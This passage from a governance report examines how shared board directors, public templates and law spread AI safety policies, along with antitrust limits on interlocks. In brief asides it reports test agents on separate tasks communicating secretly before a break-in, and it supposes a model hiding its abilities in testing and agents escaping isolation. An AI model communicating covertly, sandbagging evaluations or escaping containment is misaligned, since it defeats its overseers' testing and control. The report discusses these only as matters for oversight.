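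Copying from published documents probably mattered more. METR had posted its proposal with sample wording that anyone could use, and Anthropic had published its policy online. A lab without a policy risked looking careless beside a rival that had one. METR had also been consulting several parties on such policies, so private advice may have reached OpenAI too. Internal drafts from before September 2023 would show how much OpenAI had worked out for itself.

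Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, published its framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul. By then DeepMind had two rivals' policies to learn from, but the timing suggests the summit determined the publication date.

#### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, all published theirs that February, and xAI published a draft. The government deadline explains that timing far better than shared directors could.

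The promise was voluntary, and some companies didn't keep it. In December 2025, a year and a half later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies among the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

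The twelve policies also differ in what they cover.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
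| Schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

AI companies' safety policies changed as they spread, as golden parachutes did. Every company promised to update its policy, but four set no conditions for halting development, which could cost them far more than an update. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements on METR's list. METR seems to have drawn up that list in 2024 from the first few policies, so early adopters were bound to do well on it, and their results don't show that they were more serious.

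#### From promises to law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so these companies no longer need a director or a rival to persuade them to have one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would give regulators something to build on, and this seems to have happened.

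The law still leaves companies to decide much of what goes into their policies. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk but doesn't set them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. A shared director could now have more influence over how strict a policy is than over whether a company has one.

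### Could overlapping boards spread a weak standard?

One likely example of a weak standard is an exception for what rivals do. METR's 2023 proposal suggested that a developer might sometimes continue scaling if it believed that others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was firmer on a related question. It said the company would not treat a model's dangers as acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change.

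Such an exception may be reasonable, because a careful lab that stops alone may only fall behind a careless one. But if three labs each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival drops it, the first to drop it releases the other two. A reviewer who read only one of the policies might find it sound. A director who had recommended the same clause to all three labs would have made them likely to drop the safeguard together.

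Shared directors don't explain the clause's history so far. METR published its version for anyone to copy, and OpenAI had a competitive reason to want one.

Directors might also pass on a general habit of copying. *Second-Order Imitation* reports that large companies were more likely to imitate their competitors if they had board ties to companies in other industries that imitated theirs. The habit carried over from one kind of policy to another. A safety committee with this habit would check whether a lab's tests matched the industry's, when it should be asking whether they were good enough. Several of OpenAI's directors run other companies, and if busy boards copy more, its board may be especially prone to copying.

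An error could also spread without any overlap between boards. If several labs use the same evaluator and its tests miss a dangerous ability, all of those labs will miss it, much as companies with the same auditor were more likely to backdate options.

Researchers would need dated drafts of each policy, along with board minutes and emails, to tell these routes apart. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence because several labs could arrive at the same good idea independently, but they are less likely to choose the same arbitrary number or leave out the same test. If a mistake appeared first at one organization and then at another with the same director, the director may have carried it. If it appeared at unconnected labs in the same month, a public template or a new law would be a more likely source.

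Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gives researchers a clear starting date. They can compare the framework OpenAI had in September 2026 with later versions and look for provisions that Christiano had supported elsewhere. A provision that METR had already published would be weak evidence that the appointment influenced the framework, because OpenAI could have copied it at any time. An unpublished provision would be much better evidence if the committee's minutes showed that it came from Christiano.

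Researchers would also need to show that the provision was a mistake. The clearest sign would be a model that passed the required tests and then did what those tests were meant to catch. Researchers would have to check labs without the provision too, because a danger that nobody yet knew how to test for would get past every lab's policy.

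## Shared directors as carriers of information, including between competitors

A shared director can introduce a policy only to a board that hasn't already heard of it. If both boards read the same forums and hire from the same employers, a policy known to one is probably known to the other. How much new information a director brings therefore depends on the other connections between the two organizations.

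### Why some ties carry more news

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter asked people in a Boston suburb who had found a job through a contact how often they had been seeing that person. Only 17% said often, while 56% said occasionally and 28% rarely. Close friends tend to know one another and hear about the same jobs, whereas an acquaintance is more likely to move in other circles and hear about different ones. (Granovetter's weak tie is a distant acquaintance. The University of Oregon outline uses the term differently, for a shared director who is not an executive of either firm.)

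In *Structural Holes* (1992), Ronald Burt focuses less on how close two people are than on whether their tie connects groups that don't otherwise exchange information. He calls the gap between such groups a structural hole. A person or organization that bridges the gap hears news from both groups and can decide what to pass on, an advantage known as information brokerage.

Suppose five people work at AI safety nonprofits and five others work at a lab. Each person knows everyone in their own group, which makes ten ties per group, and no one in the other. Each person learns one new thing a month and tells all their contacts, who pass it on.

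| Ties in the network | New things each person hears about a month |
|---|---|
| All ten ties in each group, none between groups | 5 |
| One tie missing from each group, none between groups | 5 |
| All ten ties in each group, one between groups | 10 |
| All ten ties in each group, two between groups | 10 |

In two dense groups of five people, news travels by so many routes within each group that losing one makes no difference. The first tie between the groups doubles the news that all ten people hear. A second tie brings no further news, but it stops the original broker from controlling what gets through. A broker can therefore gain by keeping two groups apart, which is a reason to be wary of a funder that is the only link between a lab and its critics.

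Burt measured this with "effective size", the number of contacts a person has minus the average number of those contacts that each one knows. An ordinary member of either group has four contacts who each know the other three, so the effective size is 4 − 3 = 1, meaning the four contacts provide about as much information as one. The person with the outside tie has five contacts. Four of them each know three of the others and the fifth knows none, so the average is 2.4 and the effective size is 5 − 2.4 = 2.6.

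The example assumes that people can and will pass on whatever they learn. In a 1999 study of product development teams at a large electronics company, Morten Hansen found that weak ties helped teams find useful knowledge in other divisions but slowed them down when that knowledge was complex. A board seat avoids some of this problem because a director meets the same people for years, reads their papers and can ask questions. A director can therefore pass complicated information between organizations, whereas an acquaintance could pass on only gossip.

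Michael Useem's *The Inner Circle* (1984), which drew on interviews with executives in the United States and Britain, describes how directors themselves benefit from outside board seats. The executives valued these seats for what Useem called business scan, an overview of business conditions gained from sitting on several boards. A manufacturer's chief executive who joins a bank's board, for example, may hear that borrowers are falling behind before any published figures show it. This information benefits the manufacturer rather than the bank that offered the seat. Interviews are limited evidence of how large the benefit is, because executives may overstate it as a more respectable reason for taking a seat than pay or prestige.

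### When a director is redundant

*When Do Interlocks Matter* found that interlocks had less influence on acquisitions at companies whose chief executives belonged to the Business Roundtable. Suppose a tie to an active acquirer raises a company's chance of making an acquisition by 10 percentage points if its chief executive is not a member, but by only 4 points if they are. Roundtable membership would then seem to replace more than half of what the director provides. But Roundtable members run very large companies, which also employ more bankers and consultants, so membership may be a proxy for several sources of information.

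Another source of information in the study made interlocks more influential. This can happen if the source leads the board to ask a question that a director can answer. For example, a board that reads about a wave of acquisitions may ask the one director who has been through an acquisition how it went.

#### Do well-connected boards do better?

In *Boardroom centrality and firm performance*, Larcker, So and Wang (2013) tested whether companies with better-connected boards later had higher share returns. They ranked companies by how central their boards were in the network of shared directors. Buying shares in the most central companies and betting against the least central earned an average of 4.68% a year.

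Board rosters are public, so share prices should already reflect any advantage that investors recognize. The later returns of well-connected companies suggest that investors had underestimated them. These companies also tended to beat analysts' forecasts, and their return on assets grew faster. Larcker and colleagues found these results mainly in the companies with the most to gain from information and contacts, which were those with large growth opportunities or in difficult circumstances. *Interlocks and firm performance*, based on a sample of 3,745 manufacturing firms, likewise suggests that interlocks help more when uncertainty is greater.

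The connections came before the returns, but selection could still explain the returns, because sought-after directors may join companies that they expect to do well. Risk could also explain them. According to *Boardroom Centrality and Systematic Risk of Firms*, central boards raise a company's market beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the whole market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise or fall by 12% when the market moves by 10%, and investors usually expect higher returns for holding high-beta shares. The paper attributes central boards' effect on beta to connected companies' finances and financial policies moving together. After it controlled for beta, the return advantage of central boards shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Extra risk explains the returns better than it explains why the companies beat forecasts, so some benefit from information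 may remain.

Abramova (2021), in *Boardroom network and corporate performance*, used a better method for establishing cause. She studied boards that became less central because a director died at a company several steps away in the network, while their own business and membership stayed the same. Greater centrality lowered return on assets at companies with a lot of sensitive information, such as those that spend heavily on research, but benefited companies with little to leak. Abramova concludes that the net effect depends on the balance between the information a board collects and the information it gives away. Frontier labs spend heavily on research, so her results suggest they are among the companies with the most to lose from a well-connected board.

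### What a shared director adds in AI safety

People in AI safety share public forums such as LessWrong, conferences such as EA Global, and offices such as Constellation in Berkeley. Much of the field resembles one of the dense groups in the example, where another tie adds almost nothing.

A shared director is most useful as a source of information when the information is confidential, such as the results of tests on an unreleased model or a dispute between safety staff and managers. OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that test agents on separate tasks were communicating, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A director who heard about the agents' communication in May would have known something outsiders couldn't have learned at a conference.

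But that director would have had to keep it secret. In US corporate law, the duty of loyalty generally forbids directors to disclose a company's confidential information or use it for someone else's benefit. Delaware courts have sometimes let a director appointed by an investor share board information with that investor, if everyone understood that the director was there as its representative. This doesn't permit directors to share the information with another board they sit on.

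Suppose a lab's director also sits on an evaluator's board and learns that a model hid some of its abilities during an internal test. She can't tell the evaluator, but she can ask the lab's board to show it the results under a confidentiality agreement. If she instead urges the evaluator to study hidden abilities without saying why, she may still be misusing the lab's information, and colleagues who know she is also a director of the lab could guess the reason.

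The shared director is useful because she knows that the lab has the results and that the evaluator could use them. Whether the evaluator gets them depends on how well she can persuade the lab to share them. A lab employee who knew the evaluator's work could make the same proposal, but might find it harder to get the board's attention.

Labs can also restrict information by contract. Under OpenAI's terms for some investors in its October 2024 funding round, those with continuing access to confidential information would lose it if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. Altman described these terms in a court declaration quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). OpenAI evidently thought that someone involved with two labs might misuse what they learned, even if they meant to keep it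 confidential.

### Directors shared by rivals

A director who sits on two boards can't forget one company's plans when voting at the other. If the companies compete, the director may weaken that competition even without revealing any secrets. According to a 2020 article from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, someone with duties to two rivals may try to maximize their joint profits by discouraging them from competing.

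Section 8 of the US Clayton Act forbids anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if an agreement between the corporations to stop competing would break antitrust law. It excludes banks, which have their own rules. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, explain in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that nobody has to prove that the shared director harmed competition. Congress wanted to prevent collusion by removing the opportunity for it.

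The rule applies only if each company has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026). Even then, the companies may share a director if any of these is true of their competing sales, meaning revenue from products that compete with the other company's:

- Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200, the FTC figure for 2026.
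- Either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

These exceptions would leave competition in AI poorly protected. A lab that had raised billions of dollars but not yet sold anything could share a director with OpenAI. So could a technology company with $300 billion in sales if its competing AI products brought in $5 billion, which is less than 2% of the total. Companies that become rivals after a director's election also have a year to end the interlock. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies' rivalry grew.

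#### Nonprofits, deputies and observers

Section 8 doesn't expressly exempt nonprofits, but most AI safety nonprofits probably fall outside it. METR and Redwood Research get most of their funding from donations and grants, which are hard to describe as competing sales, and neither competes with a lab to sell AI models. The law therefore restricts almost none of the interlocks involving funders and evaluators.

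The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it controls a company that competes with Anthropic. If someone sat on both the Foundation's board and Anthropic's, OpenAI could argue that the Foundation sells nothing. That argument might well fail, because judges have refused to let companies escape Section 8 through such formalities. Christiano's past role at Anthropic's trust doesn't raise the question, since he left before joining the Foundation and the law covers only positions held at the same time.

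A company can also break the rule by choosing someone to act for it on a rival's board. In December 2024, after scrutiny from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers. The same reasoning could apply to a venture capital firm that put different partners on the boards of two labs. A court would have to decide, from the facts of each case, whether the firm was serving as a director through its partners.

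Board observers are not formally directors, but the DOJ and FTC argue that an observer can count as one in some circumstances, because otherwise a company could send someone without a vote to hear a rival's plans.

### What happened when Italy banned shared bank directors

The best evidence that shared directors can raise prices comes from Italian banks. In 2011 Italy barred directors, members of internal control bodies and top managers of banks, insurers and other financial companies from holding such posts at a competitor. Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2025), in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking*, studied what happened to the interest rates companies paid on loans after the ban.

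Many Italian companies borrow from several banks at once. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from one bank that used to share a director with a rival bank and from another that didn't. After the ban, the first bank cuts its rate by 0.30 percentage points and the second by 0.16. A change in the manufacturer's finances can't easily explain the 0.14-point gap, because both banks were lending to the same company.

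The average gap was 0.14 percentage points, which saves the borrower €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The effect was stronger when the interlocked banks had a large combined market share, as we would expect if they had been avoiding competition. The rates these banks charged also became more varied, which suggests that they had started to set rates more independently. Companies that borrowed more from these banks then increased their investment, employment and sales.

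The estimate could be too low. It compares the interlocked banks with others, so it misses part of the benefit if the others also had to cut their rates to keep customers. It helped Barone and colleagues that the ban was unexpected, but the ban didn't end every tie. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Italian interlocking ban* (2022) reports that studies disagree about how well the law worked, and that some found interlocks had declined but not disappeared entirely.

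This fits Poberejsky's finding that interlocks raise companies' returns only when they connect rivals. Prices may not be the main problem in AI, however, because labs publish most of theirs, whereas banks negotiate loan rates privately. A director shared by two labs would be more useful for learning what they keep secret, such as launch dates, pay offers to researchers or plans to buy computing power. If the labs then competed less, customers might wait longer for better models, and researchers might earn less.

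### Hoffman, Templeton and Microsoft

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its rival xAI, added a Section 8 claim to his lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024. The claim concerned two people with roles at both OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both boards until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. According to the agencies' summary, the complaint dates the overlap from March 2017, but the court dates his OpenAI seat from March 2018. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024.

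Musk and xAI asked for an injunction to bar further interlocks and stop the companies from benefiting from information they had wrongly obtained through them. The agencies' statement, filed in January 2025, took no position on the facts but argued that observers and deputies can break the rule and that a resignation doesn't automatically end a case. Two companies that had exchanged secrets through a director could keep using them after the director left, for as long as the information remained sensitive.

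In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but would have left out an argument based on the FTC Act's ban on unfair competition. Ferguson became the FTC's chair later that month. The law firm BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* described the filing as a late push by the government to expand liability, while Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* stressed that the commissioners had been unanimous about observers. Ferguson's support makes it less likely that this view belonged only to the outgoing administration.

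On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the interlock claim because she found that the plaintiffs had no present or threatened injury on the day they made it. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board about a year and a half before that day, and Templeton had left four months before it. The plaintiffs' evidence that the interlocks might resume was mainly news articles and interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left. Resigning after someone sues doesn't necessarily end a case, because the defendant could go back to the old arrangement, but Hoffman and Templeton had left before the claim was made.

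The judge therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft were competitors, whether an observer counts as a director, or how the rule applies to a nonprofit that controls a company. She also didn't separately discuss the agencies' point about information that a company keeps after an interlock ends. After this ruling, a rival that wants a court to stop an interlock has good reason to sue before the interlock ends. That may be difficult if only the two companies know how much the shared director is telling them. Government enforcers are better placed to act early. According to the DOJ and FTC, the government ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the few years before 2025.

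Musk's other claims continued. In May 2026 a jury rejected his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors found that he had filed it too late and didn't rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed another judge to mediate the remaining claims, including those on antitrust. On July 10, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, thought the court might still consider the antitrust claims but doubted their strength. The antitrust claims can include the interlock claim only if Musk has brought it again since its dismissal.

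### Should rival labs be able to share safety information?

Labs could learn a lot from each other's failures. If one lab finds that its test agents have escaped their isolation, the others could check their own systems the same week. Customers benefit when labs compete on price, but everyone could suffer if a lab repeats a dangerous mistake that a rival already understands.

A shared director would be poorly placed to pass on such a warning. Boards meet too rarely, and many directors couldn't explain the technical details. Confidentiality would also prevent the director from warning the second lab unless the first agreed. If it did agree, its engineers could give the warning faster and better.

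AI labs already share some safety information without relying on shared directors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly for this purpose. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behavior and published what they found. These arrangements can include test methods and security threats while leaving out prices and launch dates, whereas a shared director would hear about all of these.

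A shared director could discover embarrassing failures that labs may hide, which is the best argument for having one. But managers would have good reason to tell a rival's director as little as possible. An independent evaluator or a government body that tests several labs' models is more likely than a shared director to notice a common danger, and it can warn the other labs without revealing anyone's products. It has to stay separate from the labs to do this, which is why Christiano's roles in both government and OpenAI matter here too.

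Agreements to slow down are harder to separate from collusion. If two labs agreed to hold back their most capable models until both had better safeguards, the public might be safer, but customers would have fewer products to choose from and the labs might earn more from their existing ones. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A law that required the same safeguards of every lab would avoid the problem, because rivals wouldn't need a private agreement. Existing interlocks wouldn't make a private agreement any more lawful, but they would make it easier to reach and harder for outsiders to detect.

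Section 8 doesn't cover indirect interlocks, in which directors of two competitors sit together on a third organization's board. Between 2009 and 2012, a director of AT&T and a director of its rival Sprint both sat on Morgan Stanley's board. Two labs would have the same kind of tie if a director of each joined an evaluator's board. Neither director would attend the other lab's meetings, but each might see the evaluator's unpublished results on the other lab's models. The evaluator could withhold those results from them, but then part of its board couldn't review its most important work.

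## The class-cohesion thesis and the cost of dissent

If directors of two rival labs met on an evaluator's board, they might become friends and come to agree about AI policy without revealing any secrets. Many sociologists have argued that something like this happens across big business. According to their class-cohesion thesis, interlocks unite business leaders socially and help them act together politically.

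C. Wright Mills described an early version of the class-cohesion thesis in *The Power Elite* (1956). He thought the people who ran America's largest companies, its government and its armed forces formed overlapping circles, and he saw the most overlap on corporate boards. Domhoff later traced the clubs, foundations and policy groups where business leaders also meet. In *The Inner Circle*, Useem focused on the few directors who sat on many boards. He argued that they were more likely than other executives to think about what business as a whole needed, even when meeting those needs did little for their own companies.

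The thesis has three premises:

1. People who sit on a board together get to know one another.
2. Acquaintance gives them similar political views.
3. People with similar views act together, for example by funding the same candidates.

Useem's account of how directors rise explains how acquaintance could produce agreement. As Chu and Davis describe it, a new director catches the attention of a colleague who sits on many boards. If the newcomer seems suitable, the colleague recommends them for more boards and for government and civic posts, and nudges them towards the appropriate opinions. Newcomers who don't hold those opinions presumably get fewer recommendations, so well-connected directors could end up thinking alike even if nobody changed their mind.

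In Who Rules America's *Interlocking Directorates*, Domhoff points out that people know their friends and some of their friends' friends, but hardly anyone beyond that. A director of one company has no reason to know that two intermediate boards connect it to another. A short path between two directors therefore doesn't mean they know each other, and any effect on political views should be strongest among people who sit on the same board.

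### Pluralism and bank control

Pluralists think that business leaders have too many conflicting interests to act as a class. Many drew on a 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who found that 88 of America's 200 largest nonfinancial companies had no shareholder with even 20% of the stock. Berle and Means worried that the managers of these companies answered to nobody. Mizruchi (2004) recounts in *Berle and Means revisited* that sociologists after the Second World War treated the same finding as good news. They reasoned that if the owners no longer ran the companies, the old ruling class had broken up. Ralf Dahrendorf described what replaced it as "a plurality of partly agreed, partly competing, partly simply different groups".

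The theory of bank control also predicts that companies will behave alike, but because they depend on the same few lenders, as the Pujo Committee suspected. The theory fits the early 20th century better than later decades. Bankers at first sat on the boards of industrial companies, but by the 1960s banks were central to the network because they had invited industrial chief executives onto their own boards. Domhoff suggests that banks may by then have become places for coordination rather than centers of power. If so, a bank's boardroom mattered because of who met there, which is close to the class-cohesion thesis.

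If pluralists are right, companies' political donations should mostly split according to their industries' interests. Bank control theory predicts that companies with the same lender will donate similarly. The class-cohesion thesis predicts that people who share a board will donate similarly, even if they work in unrelated industries.

### Donations in 1980

Mizruchi tested these ideas in *The Structure of Corporate Political Action* (1992), which asks when companies unite. He compared the 1980 donations of 57 large manufacturers' political action committees (PACs), which collect money and give it to candidates. Two companies gave to more similar sets of candidates if their executives sat on the same bank boards.

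This is evidence against the idea that each company follows only its own interests. But it doesn't separate class cohesion from bank control very well, because the institution where the executives met was also a lender. The sample is also smaller than the 1,596 pairs suggest, because they come from only 57 companies. Each company appears in 56 pairs, so one company with unusual donations affects many comparisons.

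Val Burris (2005) studied executives' personal donations instead, also from 1980. His sample had 761 executives, 62% of whom shared a board with at least one of the others. For each pair of executives, he measured the gap between the shares of their donations that went to Republicans. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for all pairs and 24 for pairs on the same board. Sharing a board made much more difference than working in the same industry or the same state, which is the reverse of what pluralists would expect.

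A gap of ten points is substantial, but executives on the same board still disagreed a lot. It is less clear that sharing a board caused the agreement. Chief executives may recommend directors whose politics they already like, and donations from a single year can't show whether two people agreed before they met. Comparing people from the same industry rules out some commercial reasons for agreement, but not an old friendship or a shared ideology.

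Useem's claim about the inner circle has some support too. Burris's *Interlocking Directorates and Political Mobilization among Corporations and Corporate Elites* collects evidence suggesting that companies with the most ties were more pragmatic and less conservative in their donations, and lobbied more actively for free trade. The best-connected companies also tend to be very large, and large exporters profit from free trade, so this could be ordinary self-interest. Estimates that follow the same people over time are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that executives' donations became more moderate once they joined the inner circle.

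### The American network after 2000

The network behind these findings has since thinned. According to Chu and Davis, the average S&P 1500 company fell from about seven ties in 2000 to five in 2010. In 1997, directors with at least four seats connected 258 S&P 500 companies into a single group. In 2010, the largest such group had 17 companies.

The main cause was a change in whom boards wanted. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009 such a director was 0.66 times as likely. This changed abruptly between 2002 and 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors began to see multiple seats as a sign of inattention. From 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from anyone on more than six boards. Fewer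 than ten people were over the limit, so the rule removed few ties, but companies learned from it that a well-connected director could now embarrass them.

Chu and Davis then simulated how the thinner network would affect political donations. They gave each executive a starting preference for one party and moved it towards the preferences of the people on the same boards, weighting the executive's own preference ten times as heavily as each colleague's. An executive who would otherwise give 90% to Republicans would give about 78% if two colleagues preferred to give 20%, and 55% if ten did. In the simulation, executives on the same board differed by an average of 24 points on the 1997 network and 30 points on the 2010 network.

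An LSE summary of the research says that today's less connected network "allows polarised political action by corporate elites". This is a prediction from a simulation that assumes board colleagues influence each other's donations. Chu and Davis chose the strength of that influence so that the 1997 results would resemble Burris's. If the similarity Burris found came from selection rather than influence, losing ties wouldn't make directors more polarized.

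#### Unity without the old network

In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), Mizruchi explains the loss of moderation differently. He argues that strong unions, an active government and banks with interests across the economy had forced business leaders to cooperate and compromise. As these pressures weakened from the 1980s, the leaders had less reason to act together. By his account, the moderate elite was gone by the 1990s, while average distances on the board network barely changed until 2000. If that timing is right, a dense network of shared directors wasn't enough to hold the elite together.

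Joshua Murray questions whether American companies ever lost their political unity. According to Newswise, his *Interlock Globally, Act Domestically* (2017) examined the PAC donations of 127 large companies to congressional races with no incumbent. The companies gave to many of the same candidates and almost never opposed each other in the same race. They were more united when more races were close, even though we would expect close races to reveal differences in their preferences. American companies were more likely to agree if their directors sat on foreign companies' boards, but board ties between American companies made no such difference.

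Murray compared the companies with ideological PACs, which split almost perfectly by party, so even modest agreement among the companies would look like unity. Companies with directors on foreign boards are also likely to be multinationals that want the same things from tax and trade policy. The ties could reflect those shared interests rather than cause the agreement.

Mizruchi and Murray can both be right, because companies can fund the same candidates without supporting moderate, long-term policies. Murray (2017) found in a dissertation that American companies at the center of the transnational network were more conservative, whereas Burris had linked central positions in the domestic network with less conservative donations. Interlocks may therefore help a group agree without determining which positions it takes.

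Business leaders can also meet without sharing a board. Murray and Jordan (2019) argue in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance* that a stable inner circle and a growing network of policy-planning groups have offset the decline in interlocks. This makes shared directors seem less essential, which matters for AI safety because people in the field have many places to meet besides boards.

### How directors punish dissent

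A group can also stay united by making disagreement unpleasant. Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied this in *Keeping Directors In Line*, using surveys of directors and chief executives at large American companies. They wanted to know how corporate leaders had resisted investors' demands for tighter board control of management.

The study covered directors who had taken part in dismissing a chief executive or in reforms that reduced a chief executive's power, such as making someone else board chair or creating an independent committee to nominate directors. Westphal and Khanna looked at how colleagues treated these directors on the other boards where they served. They called the treatment social distancing. Colleagues left the director out of informal meetings, asked for their opinion less often, didn't build on their comments, and gossiped in front of them about people the director didn't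 know.

Directors who had supported reforms experienced more social exclusion, and those who were excluded were less likely to take part in further reforms. For example, a director might vote on company A's board to stop the chief executive from also serving as chair. Company B's chief executive hears about it and stops inviting the director to dinner before board meetings. A year later, the director decides not to pursue a similar proposal. Nobody has threatened or dismissed anyone, and company B's minutes would show nothing unusual.

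In this example, the interlock makes the punishment possible, because a director with only one seat has no second board that could exclude them. The directors with the most influence across the network also have the most colleagues who can shun them.

The study has some weaknesses. Directors who push through reforms may be more argumentative than others, and colleagues might avoid them for that reason. Surveys also record how people remember being treated, and a director who has just fought with a chief executive may see snubs where there were none. Norms have also changed since the study. Soon after it, the New York Stock Exchange began to require independent nominating committees, so a director who supports one today is unlikely to offend anyone. Directors could still punish dissenting colleagues, but it would have to be for different behavior.

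Other research suggests that the penalty for dissent also affects future board appointments. James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that directors who monitor management closely are very unlikely to become prominent in the board network (Emerald Group Publishing). The most efficient way to gain seats was to flatter those who controlled appointments and avoid interfering in management's decisions. Richard Benton found that elite connections helped managers keep control of public companies through 2006, at shareholders' expense (Ciciora, 2016, *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment*).

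Loyalty among chief executives can also break down. Westphal and Zajac, in *Defections from the Inner Circle*, argue that chief executives normally protect one another when they serve as outside directors. But those whose own boards have tightened control over them may support the same change elsewhere, because they no longer feel they owe other chief executives deference. This suggests that shunning works best while reformers are rare, since a reformer will find allies on other boards once enough chief executives have lived with a stricter one.

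#### Which AI directors could be shunned

At OpenAI, this kind of pressure would fall mainly on directors with careers in business. A chief executive who voted to halt a major release might get a cool reception from other chief executives on boards where he or she serves or hopes to serve. Kolter and Christiano would have less to fear, because their reputations depend more on the opinions of other researchers.

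Researchers can shun people too. If Christiano approved a release that most of his friends in AI safety considered reckless, they might invite him to fewer meetings and stop asking what he thought. This could make him more cautious, or just more worried about how his decisions looked to them. A committee whose members came from different circles would be harder for any one circle to intimidate.

### Shared beliefs in AI safety

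Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make the fullest argument that the field is socially cohesive. They describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, the study of existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) and longtermism (the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority). They examine how members build the field and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. People trained in this community then take its ideas to companies, universities and governments.

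Much of this resembles Useem's inner circle. Newcomers meet established members, who advise them and recommend them for jobs, and they learn which questions the group considers important. Many people in the group also depend on the same few funders, and some are married to one another. But the meeting places Ahmed and colleagues examined aren't boards, and the forums, career advisers and competitions would continue even if every shared director in AI safety resigned.

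The labs' leaders have also agreed without sharing a board. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave up little by signing it. The next year, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, including both labs, to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had won amendments to it, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

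Shared belief seems to explain most of the agreement in AI safety better than shared boards do. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk before the company had a board, and Karnofsky knew Dario Amodei and Christiano well before he became a director of OpenAI. Board seats went to people who already agreed. Serving on a board may still have kept some of them in closer contact or made them more sympathetic to a particular lab. Researchers could test this by comparing what Open Philanthropy's grantees and Anthropic wrote about proposed laws before and after Muehlhauser left the company's board in 2024. Bertrand and colleagues made a similar comparison between companies' comments and those of the nonprofits they funded. If Muehlhauser's seat had been producing agreement, the grantees' and Anthropic's positions should have moved apart after he left.

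Even a shared belief doesn't guarantee joint action. Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone work at frontier labs because they want careful developers to stay ahead. Others share that fear but campaign to shut the labs down.

### Political money on opposite sides

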